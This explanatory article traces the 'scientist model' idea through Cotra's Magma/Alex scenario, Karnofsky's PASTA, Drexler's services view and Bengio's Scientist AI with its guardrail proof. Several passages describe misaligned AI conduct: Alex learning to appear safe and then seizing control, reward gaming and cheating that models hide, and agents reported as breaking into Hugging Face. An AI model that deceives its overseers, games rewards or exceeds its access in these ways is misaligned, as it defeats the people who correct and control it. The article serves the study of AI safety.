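# The "scientist model": a single general-purpose AI research system and why it is treated as a strategic threshold

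## Where the term comes from

A scientist model is a single trained AI model with flexible, general-purpose research skills that can advance many sciences and technologies on its own. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the phrase this meaning in 2022, in a scenario about an imaginary AI company. A company could copy the model to create a whole research workforce, which is why forecasters, AI companies and security analysts treat its arrival as a possible turning point.

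The model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network performs its tasks well. The trained network is the base model, and each running instance of it is a copy. A copy that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, is an agent. One model can therefore act as many workers, and in Cotra's scenario the company runs hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies. It has enough chips for this because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it.

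### Transformative AI

Cotra was building on work by her manager, Holden Karnofsky. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority and wanted a name for the kind of AI it had in mind. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) proposed "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution.

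That leaves a great deal to judgement, as he admitted, so he added a more detailed definition with three alternative conditions. The first was that AI could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of human labour. The second was that surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI drove the transition. The third was that AI systems could perform "all the necessary functions of human scientists", unaided, in developing another technology that then drove it. This last condition closely matches the scientist model, which was named six years later. Karnofsky used "unaided" only to describe what the AI would be able to do, and he thought that human scientists and AI might well make faster progress together.

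Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system could qualify without consciousness, emotions, or many human abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, had to be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, according to the definition Karnofsky took from Wikipedia.

In another respect the bar is very high, and people tend to miss this. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who saw the definition misunderstood it. Years later, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that the Industrial Revolution raised growth in the leading economies from well below 1% a year to about 2%. Electricity, television and the computer then arrived without visibly raising growth any further. By this measure, an AI technology that mattered as much as the computer would not be transformative.

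### PASTA

In 2021, Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* gave the scientific route to such a transition its own name, the Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA. PASTA is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky singled it out because he thought that the supply of human minds is what limits innovation and that PASTA would remove that limit.

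Karnofsky avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because he thought it carried unnecessary baggage. He was arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and something narrower than AGI would be enough to make it so. A machine that could do every scientist's job but no novelist's would count as PASTA, even though it wouldn't meet the usual definition of AGI.

He also let the term cover either a single system or a collection of systems that could together do the job, and he expected a collection. Developers might train some AIs to write papers and others to design or criticise blueprints. "Judge" AIs could learn to spot errors or assess originality, and developers could use their verdicts to train further AIs, while "manager" AIs assigned the work. Karnofsky described a single AI learning by trial and error to play a game called "Cause scientific and technological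 advancement", with a panel of human judges scoring its moves, but he meant this only to give readers an intuition and called it wildly impractical as a plan. He thought it more likely that many products, each with its own source of revenue, would take over one research task after another until some set of them could do everything that had once required a person.

### Magma and Alex

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Cotra imagined a company, Magma, that trains one model, Alex, to advance frontier science by itself. Magma's interests include chip design, biotechnology, materials, energy, robotics, software and machine learning. Cotra defined the scientist model as PASTA in the form of "a single unified transformative model" with flexible, general-purpose research skills. Magma first trains Alex as a generic scientist,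 and copies of Alex then specialise through further training or by learning a field from a few examples. Cotra contrasted this with Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, in which developers build separate models from the ground up for different kinds of work.

She wrote about loss of control, arguing that if three assumptions all held, AI systems with aims their developers did not intend would more likely than not take over from humanity.

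Under the "racing forward" assumption, AI companies try to build the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined. Under the assumption that "human feedback on diverse tasks" scales far, training larger and larger models on more and harder tasks, with human judgement central to the scoring, eventually produces models that can advance science and technology autonomously. Developers need no fundamentally new method to get there. Under the "naive safety effort" assumption, companies work hard to make models behave well day to day but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

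Cotra adopted the racing and safety assumptions to see what would follow if nobody took special measures, as a starting point for discussing which measures to take, not because she believed them. She did find the assumption about training plausible, but said she would not defend it in the post. The scientist model is therefore a premise of her argument, and the post does not provide evidence that such a model is possible or on its way.

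### How Magma trains Alex

Magma wants Alex to do anything a human scientist could do at a desk with a computer. That includes searching the internet, writing emails, holding calls with collaborators, using design software, programming, and training other AI models. To keep the scenario concrete, Cotra imagines that Alex receives an image of a screen and responds with a keystroke or mouse movement.

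Magma uses gradient descent throughout training. Each time Alex attempts an example, the procedure slightly changes the numbers in Alex's network so that Alex would do a little better on that example next time. Alex becomes skilled through many of these small changes.

Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in text, video and many other kinds of data. Cotra thought this could teach Alex more than it seems to, because a model can predict one narrow kind of text by memorising, but to predict many kinds very accurately it needs some understanding of how things work, including cause and effect and ordinary human psychology.

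Magma then trains Alex to imitate people by taking the action a person would take in the same situation, perhaps using screen recordings and keystroke logs from its employees' laptops. By the end of this stage, Alex uses a computer roughly the way people do, whereas an untrained network would press keys at random.

Reinforcement learning comes next. Cotra divides it into episodes, each made up of a series of steps. At each step Alex observes something and acts, and sometimes it receives a numerical reward. Training pushes it towards the actions that bring the largest discounted sum of rewards up to the end of the episode. At step *t* of an episode with *T* steps, that sum is *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …, continuing to step *T*, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

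Training on varied tasks is supposed to make Alex a generalist. It might solve olympiad mathematics problems and earn more for quick, correct answers. It might play chess, poker or StarCraft, where Magma could give a win by cheating a much lower score than an honest loss. The reward for software could depend on speed, bugs and style. The reward for business advice could depend on how sensible the idea sounds to human evaluators and how well it works when people try it. People don't have to grade everything by hand, since they can use the score in a game.

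Magma tries to make Alex safe in the same way. Evaluators reward helpful and ethical conduct and penalise deceit. When researchers find a fault, they write new training cases to correct it, then test Alex on cases they had held back. Cotra expected this to remove every fault that Magma could detect. But she worried that it would also teach Alex to look safe whether or not it was, and that Alex would seize control once people could no longer stop it.

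Very little of this method was new in 2022. Developers had already used prediction to train the language model GPT-3, imitation to begin training AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system, and reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models follow instructions. Alex differs from these systems in the size and design of its network, the quality of its data, and the range and difficulty of its tasks. Cotra called the method a baseline because she thought that a team with a suitable untrained network, enough computation and money for a great deal of human labour might be able to start at once.

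Magma puts copies of Alex to work on real research, gives them access to the internet, and keeps training the model on the results. In the story, the copies achieve decades' worth of innovation in months, partly because their discoveries fund, or directly produce, more and better copies.

### A deliberate simplification

Cotra said this scenario was "not my mainline picture". In it, Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run, with a fairly clear separation between the laboratory and the outside world, and earlier AI has not yet done much to speed up research or economic growth. She instead expected slower progress and more division of labour among models. Companies would train and improve large models continuously over many years, and the most advanced systems would owe much of their ability to the experience of predecessors already in use.

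She told the less likely story because it made her argument much easier to explain, and she believed the argument would mostly carry over to the likelier cases. She also did not think the story was absurd. She put the chance of transformative AI within ten years above 5%, and thought that the sooner it came, the more likely it was to come in roughly this way. She also wanted to persuade machine learning researchers she had met who found the Alex route much more probable than she did, but worried much less about models seeking power. Convincing them that the danger was high on that route would advance the discussion.

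AI development in 2026 looks more like Cotra's main expectation than like Alex's single run. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (November 2026) that the AI company Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, while its researchers used AI as an assistant in their work. Cotra by then worked at METR, the research organisation that had investigated the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quoted her view that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own safety policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". In machine learning, at least, research began to speed up well before any single moment like Magma's release of Alex.

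### One post, many names

The phrase "scientist model" never became a standard term. In the sense used here, it appears mainly in one post by Cotra. Even Karnofsky did not use it when he borrowed her scenario for *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*. He kept Magma, added an imaginary international agency to monitor AI projects, and asked what the two should do as transformative AI arrived.

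Other writers use different names for related ideas. Barnett and Gillen wrote about AIs "capable of hard, novel science" in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (2024). The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has milestones for a superhuman coder and an AI researcher. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns", followed by a fully automated workforce. These terms differ in meaning. An automated AI researcher, for example, does AI research and development and might be of no use to a virologist.

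Cotra has since adopted a different term, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which she used in the 80,000 Hours interview and credited to Ryan Greenblatt. It means a system that outperforms the best human expert at any task a person can do remotely from a computer, so it covers much besides science. She expected such a system in the early 2030s, by which time weaker AI would already have changed the world.

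She also told a story to explain why "AGI" was an unsuitable term. At a conference in New York, a moderator asked her panel whether AI that could do everything humans can do was more likely than not by 2030, and most of the panellists raised their hands. Most also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them on this, they retreated to saying that AGI more or less existed already. Her story supports Karnofsky's decision to avoid the term.

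Cotra wrote little about military power in the 2022 post. She said that someone, "perhaps an authoritarian government", would race to build such systems if it could. Near the end, she wrote that companies or countries that pulled ahead might gain a drastic advantage, "either economically or militarily". She gave this as a reason people might interpret ambiguous safety evidence too optimistically, and did not explain how a laboratory's discoveries would become an advantage in war. Karnofsky went a little further in his sequel, writing that advanced AI might develop powerful weapons and that several actors might make credible bids for lasting global dominance.

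## What counts as a scientist model

Cotra's one-sentence definition of the scientist model leaves room for disagreement about whether a particular AI system qualifies. Her description of Alex is detailed enough to give five checkable conditions. The system must be a single trained model, have skill in many fields, cover the whole research loop, work autonomously at the frontier of knowledge, and specialise when needed by learning more, without its developers having to build a new system.

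### The five conditions

The requirement of a single model allows any number of copies but excludes a collection of separately trained systems, even one that meets Karnofsky's definition of PASTA. The model can use tools. If it decides when to run a simulation program and how to interpret the result, it is still doing the research, just as a chemist who uses a mass spectrometer is still doing the chemistry. Cotra thought that Alex might begin by building more powerful and more specialised AI systems, which would then develop the new technologies. Alex would still count as a scientist model, even though those systems would be separate models, because it would have qualified before it built them.

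A scientist model must work across fields, so a system confined to one field doesn't qualify, however far it surpasses people there. Magma wants Alex to work in seven areas, from biotechnology to software, but Cotra set no minimum number. Counting fields would be a poor test because some overlap much more than others. A model that did good work in both virology and compiler design, which have almost nothing in common, would probably have skills that carried over to other fields. Good work in two branches of organic chemistry would be weaker evidence of such skills, since both use much the same methods.

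A scientist reads the literature, notices a gap, picks a problem, proposes hypotheses, thinks of experiments that could tell them apart, chooses one and runs it. The scientist then decides which hypothesis survived, writes up the result, judges whether it is any good and starts again. A program that searches the literature or suggests hypotheses covers only part of this loop, and so does a laboratory machine that follows a script.

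The steps that call for judgement are also the hardest to teach by Magma's method. A game of chess produces a clear result within hours, but researchers may need years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing, and even then they may disagree. This is less of a problem in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested this gap between labour and judgement in work that appears in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). They gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computation and the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Two cases are a small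 sample, but they show how a system can do most of the labour of research without making substantial progress on the question it was given.

Under this definition, a system is autonomous if it makes the scientific decisions itself. Alex qualifies, although Magma's staff tell it what they want, score its results and pay for what it needs, much as a funder does for a laboratory. A system would not be autonomous if it stopped every hour so that a researcher could choose its next step. "Frontier" means that the results must be new to experts in the field, which excludes an AI that can only reproduce published findings or pass doctoral examinations.

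None of this specifies how much a scientist model must speed up science. Karnofsky wrote about automating the activities needed to "speed up" science, which could mean progress that is 5% faster or a hundred times faster. In Cotra's story, decades of innovation happen in months, but that is a forecast of what happens when a company runs an enormous number of copies. It is better to keep the forecast out of the definition, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a system was a scientist model until they saw whether the forecast came true.

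The last condition, that copies specialise through examples or further training, rules out designing one network and training programme for virology and another for batteries. The distinction is less clear if the further training is very long. A company that spent as much on turning its generalist into a virologist as it had spent on the generalist would in effect have built a second system. The distinction matters because a company with a scientist model could move much of its research workforce from batteries to vaccines without starting again.

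### The desk and the laboratory

Cotra presents Alex as a form of PASTA, but Magma trains Alex only for desk work. PASTA must also automate many activities that don't happen at a desk, such as handling cell cultures, looking after mice, loading furnaces and repairing vacuum pumps.

Cotra's answer is scattered through the post, partly in footnotes. Once Magma releases Alex, the company can let copies spend money on investments or hiring, and operate machinery remotely if robotics research requires it. Cotra imagined copies sending out designs for chips and robots, and orders for synthesised DNA and chemicals. She also suggested that Magma could train the copies on whether experiments bore out their hypotheses, which requires someone or something to run the experiments.

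The easiest way for an AI to get laboratory work done is to buy it. Commercial laboratories already synthesise DNA and run standard tests for a fee, and human scientists order from them by computer. An AI could do the same, though only for procedures that a supplier offers.

Alex could also write instructions for people to follow. This would work in any field with trained technicians, and it is close to what Karnofsky seems to have had in mind. In his imaginary game of scientific advancement, the AI's moves included writing designs and instructions for new experiments, but he didn't mention carrying them out. On a strict reading of his definition, however, a technician's work is still a human activity that science needs, so a system that relies on technicians has not automated everything.

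Adding robots would satisfy even the strict reading. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as indispensable. It reports that nobody had yet demonstrated a system that combined physical and computer-based research across diverse fields, as human scientists do. According to the paper, this gap matters most in biology, medicine and engineering, where researchers must handle samples and operate equipment.

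Separating scientific control from manual labour reconciles the two definitions. A scientist model has to do all the thinking and be able to direct physical work and learn from the outcome, but it doesn't have to do the physical work itself. On this reading, Alex can be a scientist model while human technicians run its experiments, and Magma gets PASTA in the strict sense only when it adds machines that can replace the technicians.

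Suppose this fails because suppliers refuse Alex's orders, skilled technicians are scarce and robots are too clumsy. Of Magma's seven areas, software engineering and machine learning would be almost unaffected, as would the parts of chip design that engineers do in simulation. In biotechnology, materials, energy and manufacturing, Alex could still reanalyse old data and propose hypotheses, but it often couldn't test them. It would then be a scientist model only for computational fields, which is much narrower than the definition, although those fields include machine learning, which could produce a better Alex.

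### Hard cases

The conditions are easier to judge when applied to particular systems. Each system in the table below is assumed to run on one trained model, so only the other four conditions are in doubt.

| System | Many fields | Whole research loop | Autonomous at the frontier | Learns new fields | Scientist model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | No | No | No | No | No |
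| Model that proves famous theorems but runs no experiments | Not shown | Only if it also chooses problems | Yes, in mathematics | Not shown | Not on this evidence |
| Model that does only AI research | No | Yes, in AI | Yes, in AI | No | No, but it might build one |
| Model that designs experiments for human technicians | Yes | Yes, with human hands | Yes, if people only follow instructions | Yes | Yes |
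| Robotic laboratory run by a language model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Only if the model would qualify in other laboratories too |

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists have found it extremely useful, but it clearly isn't a scientist model, because it doesn't decide which protein is worth studying or what the shape implies for a disease.

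The theorem prover's lack of experiments doesn't disqualify it, because pure mathematics doesn't need a laboratory. A model could cover the whole research loop in mathematics by forming its own conjectures, deciding which ones matter and proving them. Proving a famous theorem demonstrates only the last of these steps, because mathematicians had already posed the problem and recognised its importance. The larger gap is that the prover hasn't been shown to work in other fields. If it is a general language model, it may also be good at chemistry, but someone would have to test that.

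A model that does only AI research can run its own experiments, since they take place inside computers, and it may well cover the whole loop. It is still too narrow to count as a scientist model. The definition is the worst guide to strategic importance here, because such a model could design and train a scientist model as its next project.

A model that relies on human technicians counts as a scientist model only if the technicians contribute nothing but skilled labour. Technicians in real laboratories often do more, such as noticing that a culture looks odd, suspecting the reagent and changing the procedure without telling anyone. One way to check would be to replace them with others who have the same training but know nothing about the project. If the research continues just as well, the model is doing the science, but if it falters, the original technicians were contributing some of it.

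Running a robotic laboratory doesn't make a model a scientist model. For example, a language model might pick the next mixture to test from a few hundred possible battery materials. It works in one field, on a problem that people chose, with a method that people designed, so it isn't a scientist model even if no human enters the lab for a month. A model that meets the other conditions would qualify whether robots or human technicians carried out its experiments.

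### Neighbouring terms

Cotra mostly avoided the term "AGI", but thought it would be reasonable to call Alex "an AGI" even if it couldn't do every task as well as a person. Scientist models and AGI overlap, but neither category contains the other. Like PASTA, a scientist model can fall short of AGI because it lacks skills that science doesn't need. An AI that matched an ordinary person at everything might count as AGI on some definitions but not as a scientist model, since most people can't advance the frontier of physics.

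Superintelligence is a higher bar than a scientist model has to meet. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) uses "AGI" for AI with intelligence comparable to humans' and "artificial superintelligence" for AI that surpasses it. One copy of a scientist model might be no more brilliant than a good professor. Cotra assumed that Magma's models would be far more capable than humans "at least collectively", with much of the advantage coming from numbers and speed. A copy of Alex, for example, can read thousands of pages in a few minutes. She also expected the copies to improve themselves, so a scientist model could lead to superintelligence without being superintelligent at first.

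Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, used the term "STEM-level AGI" in a 2023 essay on why he expected AGI to end in disaster. He meant an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. Such a system might still be bad at physics if, like many clever people, it had never studied the subject. A scientist model would almost certainly be a STEM-level AGI, but a STEM-level AGI would not count as a scientist model if it had not yet learned any science or could not carry a research project from start to finish.

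The closest match to Alex comes from an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The model could work on its own for days or weeks and use everything available to a person working by computer. It would have no body, but it could direct laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, and could train some of them further for particular tasks.

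Amodei's description includes nearly every element of Alex, including the answer to the problem of the desk. But Amodei was describing a workforce, and the scientist model is the system a company copies to make one. A company with a scientist model and only enough chips for 50 copies would have the workforce of a good research institute, not of a country. Amodei also sets a higher bar for individual talent, which includes writing good novels.

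Zhang and colleagues used the name "autonomous generalist scientist" for a system of AI agents and robots that would handle the whole research process, with modules for reviewing literature, writing a proposal, running experiments, preparing a paper and giving the other modules critical feedback. They also proposed a scale of automation. At level 0, scientists use no AI. At level 1, they use tools such as ChatGPT for narrow tasks, and at level 2, an assistant gathers information and runs simulations under supervision. Level 3 adds robots, and the system does experiments in partnership with people. A level 4 system needs only minimal guidance, and a level 5 system surpasses human scientists and works without them.

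A scientist model with a well-equipped laboratory would belong at about level 4. Without the laboratory it has no obvious place on the scale, because Zhang and colleagues ranked intellectual independence and physical ability together. It could excel at theory, and so have some features of level 4, but lack the robots of level 3. Zhang and colleagues' system could also consist of many separately trained models, so it is closer to PASTA than to Alex.

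### Bengio's Scientist AI

The scientist model is most easily confused with Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", which has nearly the same name but almost the opposite design. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, did some of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Magma trains Alex to imitate people and then rewards it for results. Bengio and his colleagues wanted to avoid both steps, because an AI that imitates people may pick up their goals along with their knowledge, and one that learns from rewards may find ways of getting them that nobody intended. They proposed a system that would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it.

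They divided agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness. The Scientist AI would have a great deal of intelligence, very little ability to act and no goals. One part of it, the world model, proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data and works out how probable each theory is. The other part, the inference machine, uses those theories to answer questions. If *D* is the data and *T* stands for a theory, the ideal probability of an answer *Y* under conditions *X* is

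*P*(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × *P*(*T* | *D*),

with the sum taken over all the theories. Each theory implies some probability for *Y*, and the theories that the data support count for more. If two good theories disagree about whether a drug is safe, the system should give an intermediate probability. It should not confidently report the view of whichever theory is slightly ahead. Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the sum.

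Several features of the design are supposed to keep the system from having goals. Each consistent question has exactly one correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. The starting assumptions also favour short theories, so adding ten bits of hidden instructions to a theory would divide its initial probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

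Such a system could still help with experiments. An experiment is informative if its outcome would help distinguish between competing theories. For a theory *T*, an experiment *e* and an outcome *o*, log[*P*(*o* | *T*, *e*) / *P*(*o* | *e*)] is large when the theory makes the outcome much more likely than it would otherwise seem. The average of this quantity over theories and outcomes is the experiment's expected information gain. Bengio and colleagues planned to train one network to estimate this gain from simulated results and another to propose experiments with high estimated gain. The Scientist AI would screen out dangerous or unethical proposals, people would carry out or simulate the rest, and the results would go back into the data.

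Bengio's proposed system is not a scientist model by the conditions above because, although it might have the breadth, it intentionally lacks autonomy. He disagrees with the makers of systems like Alex about whether advancing science requires an agent. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that protein-structure prediction had made great progress without one, and that most research projects stay within a single domain, where a narrow system may be enough. Cotra assumed the opposite for her scenario, in which Magma wants Alex to make creative plans for open-ended goals because that skill is so useful for automating research.

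Both positions have some merit, but information gain can't determine which uncertainties are worth resolving. An experiment might reveal a great deal about the colouring of beetles and be of no use to anyone. Someone has to choose the problem, and in Bengio's design people do. His system could therefore make human scientists much more productive but would not replace them. It is also closer to Alex than it looks, because, as Bengio and colleagues noted, anyone could turn it into an agent by feeding its own outputs and new observations back into the next question.

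### The safety case

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave the proposal a mathematical form. Its central component, the Predictor, assigns probabilities to statements. Before training, another process labels the data to distinguish claims from facts. If a blogger writes that a supplement cures colds, the data record as fact only that the blogger wrote it. Whether the supplement works is hidden, so the Predictor has to estimate how likely that is. The Predictor is meant to learn from human writing by explaining why people wrote what they did, without learning to talk like them.

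Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The Predictor may still forecast those effects. Ordinary software around the Predictor handles any actions, under rules that people can inspect.

That software includes a guardrail that checks each answer before releasing it. The guardrail takes the Predictor's estimates of the probability *p* of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it, and compares their log-odds, log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by at least a limit the designers set, the guardrail withholds it. An increase in the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, for example, raises the log-odds by about 0.70.

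The danger is that training might produce a Predictor that underestimates harm and so gets bad answers past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues proved a limit on the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

This result comes from sorting possible Predictors into bands by how well they score in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If no band has more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion and training can multiply the share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

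The proof takes only a few lines once *C* and *R* are in place, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argued that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offered this figure only to give a sense of scale. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because errors in a neural network are often far from independent. A single misconception about depression could lead to the same misjudgement in thousands of conversations.

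No one can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Bengio and colleagues suggested searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it. Their argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or the safety of agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. They specified what the labelling process must achieve but did not provide a finished method for it. The work makes a serious theoretical case for a design, but much of the engineering remains to be done.

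### From proposal to product

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to do that engineering. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* covered its launch in June 2025, when he argued that the world could have the scientific benefits of AI without building agents. By January 2026 he was much more hopeful about a technical solution than three years earlier, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). He also acknowledged that most leading AI companies were still betting on agents.

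LawZero was still small in July, with a staff of about 40 and hopes of reaching 100 within a year, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its managers had not decided what the eventual product would be. They first wanted to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models, and might later build a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing core parts of the Scientist AI.

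In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero still expected its Scientist AI to generate hypotheses in medicine, climate science and other fields. It also said it was working on agentic extensions, which would bring the system somewhat closer to those Bengio set out to avoid.

In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interview from November 2026, Bengio said he had come to expect serious trouble sooner because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. LawZero had therefore turned to shorter-term goals. It now wanted to show that developers could train AI without almost systematically teaching it to cheat and hide the cheating.

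## One system or many

A scientist model must be a single trained model, but Eric Drexler thought that AI could automate science without one. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which many systems with limited jobs share the research and none plans broadly.

### Research as a set of services

A service, in Drexler's sense, performs a bounded task. His frequent example was translation, which ends once the translated text is produced. A translation system might need superhuman knowledge of chemistry and history, but the task doesn't require it to make plans about the future. Some services coordinate other services, and some build new ones. Building a service is itself a series of tasks, such as working out what a client wants, suggesting a design, testing it and upgrading it after release. Once AI does most of these tasks, AI is improving AI without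 any system rewriting itself.

Drexler applied this to biomedical research. Developing one diagnostic test involves inventing techniques, running experiments, modeling biological systems, comparing proposals and allocating money. He expected developers to automate these jobs separately. He found it hard to imagine them treating biomedicine, or even cancer research alone, as one task for a generic system to learn.

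Drexler's underlying reason was that much of human knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks. An organic chemist and a customer relations manager can train at the same time because neither needs to know much of what the other knows, and their employer would gain little by merging their daily work. Drexler thought the same was true of machines. A single system that did everything would need a similar division of labour inside it, where people would find it harder to inspect. Separate services would also make independent checks easier, since one system could look for faults in the work of another trained on different data.

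Drexler presented a translation network that Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017 as evidence that even a seemingly indivisible task leads to specialisation. The network contained thousands of small "expert" networks, which came to specialise in different features of language during training, although nobody had assigned them those roles. But the example also supports the single-system view, because the experts were all parts of one trained model. Specialisation alone therefore doesn't show that developers will need many models.

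### The case for one general model

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on the language model GPT-2. Over the next few years, AI companies adopted a method he had barely discussed. They trained a large "foundation model" on broad data and then adapted it to particular jobs at much lower cost.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reply written more than four years after his report, illustrates the economics with invented figures. Suppose that it costs $1 trillion to build a system from scratch for any one task. Suppose also that a general model costs $999 billion, and that adapting it costs $1 billion per task. The total costs for *N* tasks, in billions of dollars, are

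separate systems: 1,000*N*

one adapted model: 999 + *N*.

Building a separate system and adapting a general model cost the same for one task. For 100 tasks, the separate systems cost $100 trillion and the adapted model about $1.1 trillion. Separate services would arrive one after another as each became worth building, but once a company had paid for the general model, it could automate almost everything else quickly.

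The result depends heavily on adaptation being cheap. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, a company automating 100 tasks would save only about half. The savings therefore depend largely on how much of what a model learns for one field carries over to the next.

There are good reasons to expect a lot to carry over from one task to another. Cotra points out that a model can't master very varied data by memorising. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build them once. Virologists and materials scientists, for example, both have to read papers critically, analyse data and notice when a result is too good to be true.

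Ngo also doubted that difficult work divides neatly into services. As he wrote his comments on Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on much else that he knew. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing. Designing an experiment is often hard to divide too, because the hypothesis, the equipment and the likely sources of error all affect the same decision.

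A general model might also combine ideas from distant fields. Physicists discovered nuclear magnetic resonance while studying atomic nuclei, and others later used it to image the inside of the body. Specialist services could find a connection like that if a coordinator asked each one the right question, but the coordinator would have to suspect the connection first. Ngo thought combining services for new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. A coordinator trained to do this over long projects might itself be the general agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

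Ngo guessed that Drexler would reply by dividing the coordinator into bounded services too. They would then disagree about whether a system of such services could compete with a unified one. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that it could not. He thought AIs that act for themselves would be more intelligent, efficient and valuable than AIs that only inform people's decisions.

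### What Drexler conceded

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas language models were a single technology that could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He wrote that this significantly but not decisively weakened his argument that a system with such broad abilities would be too complex. But he thought general models made specialisation easier, because developers could adapt them to focused roles.

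Eric Drexler didn't accept that anyone needed a powerful, unified agent. He knew of no persuasive argument that one would be more valuable or safer than a group of agents with limited tasks, although he thought developers would probably build one anyway. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he called intelligence a resource, not an entity, and described models copied across many machines and working in thousands of roles. This arrangement is compatible with a scientist model, since all the copies could come from one trained network.

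Cost still gives companies a reason to use specialised models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* accepts that a general model is more expensive to run, so a company that needs only translation will want something smaller. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, expected specialised models to keep a slight price advantage even if the best general models became much cheaper. In a research programme, the agent that chooses the next experiment may need very broad knowledge, but an agent that sorts a million microscope images probably doesn't.

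Karnofsky and Cotra both expected something between Drexler's services and Alex, with some division of labour among AIs. Karnofsky thought some of these AIs might first learn general skills through a huge amount of trial and error, then learn a science from textbooks as a student does. Cotra allowed that a route like Drexler's might produce transformative AI from models that could plan well only in narrow domains, but she thought Alex's kind of training would very probably produce a model that could plan across about as many domains as people can.

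### General models and models built for one science

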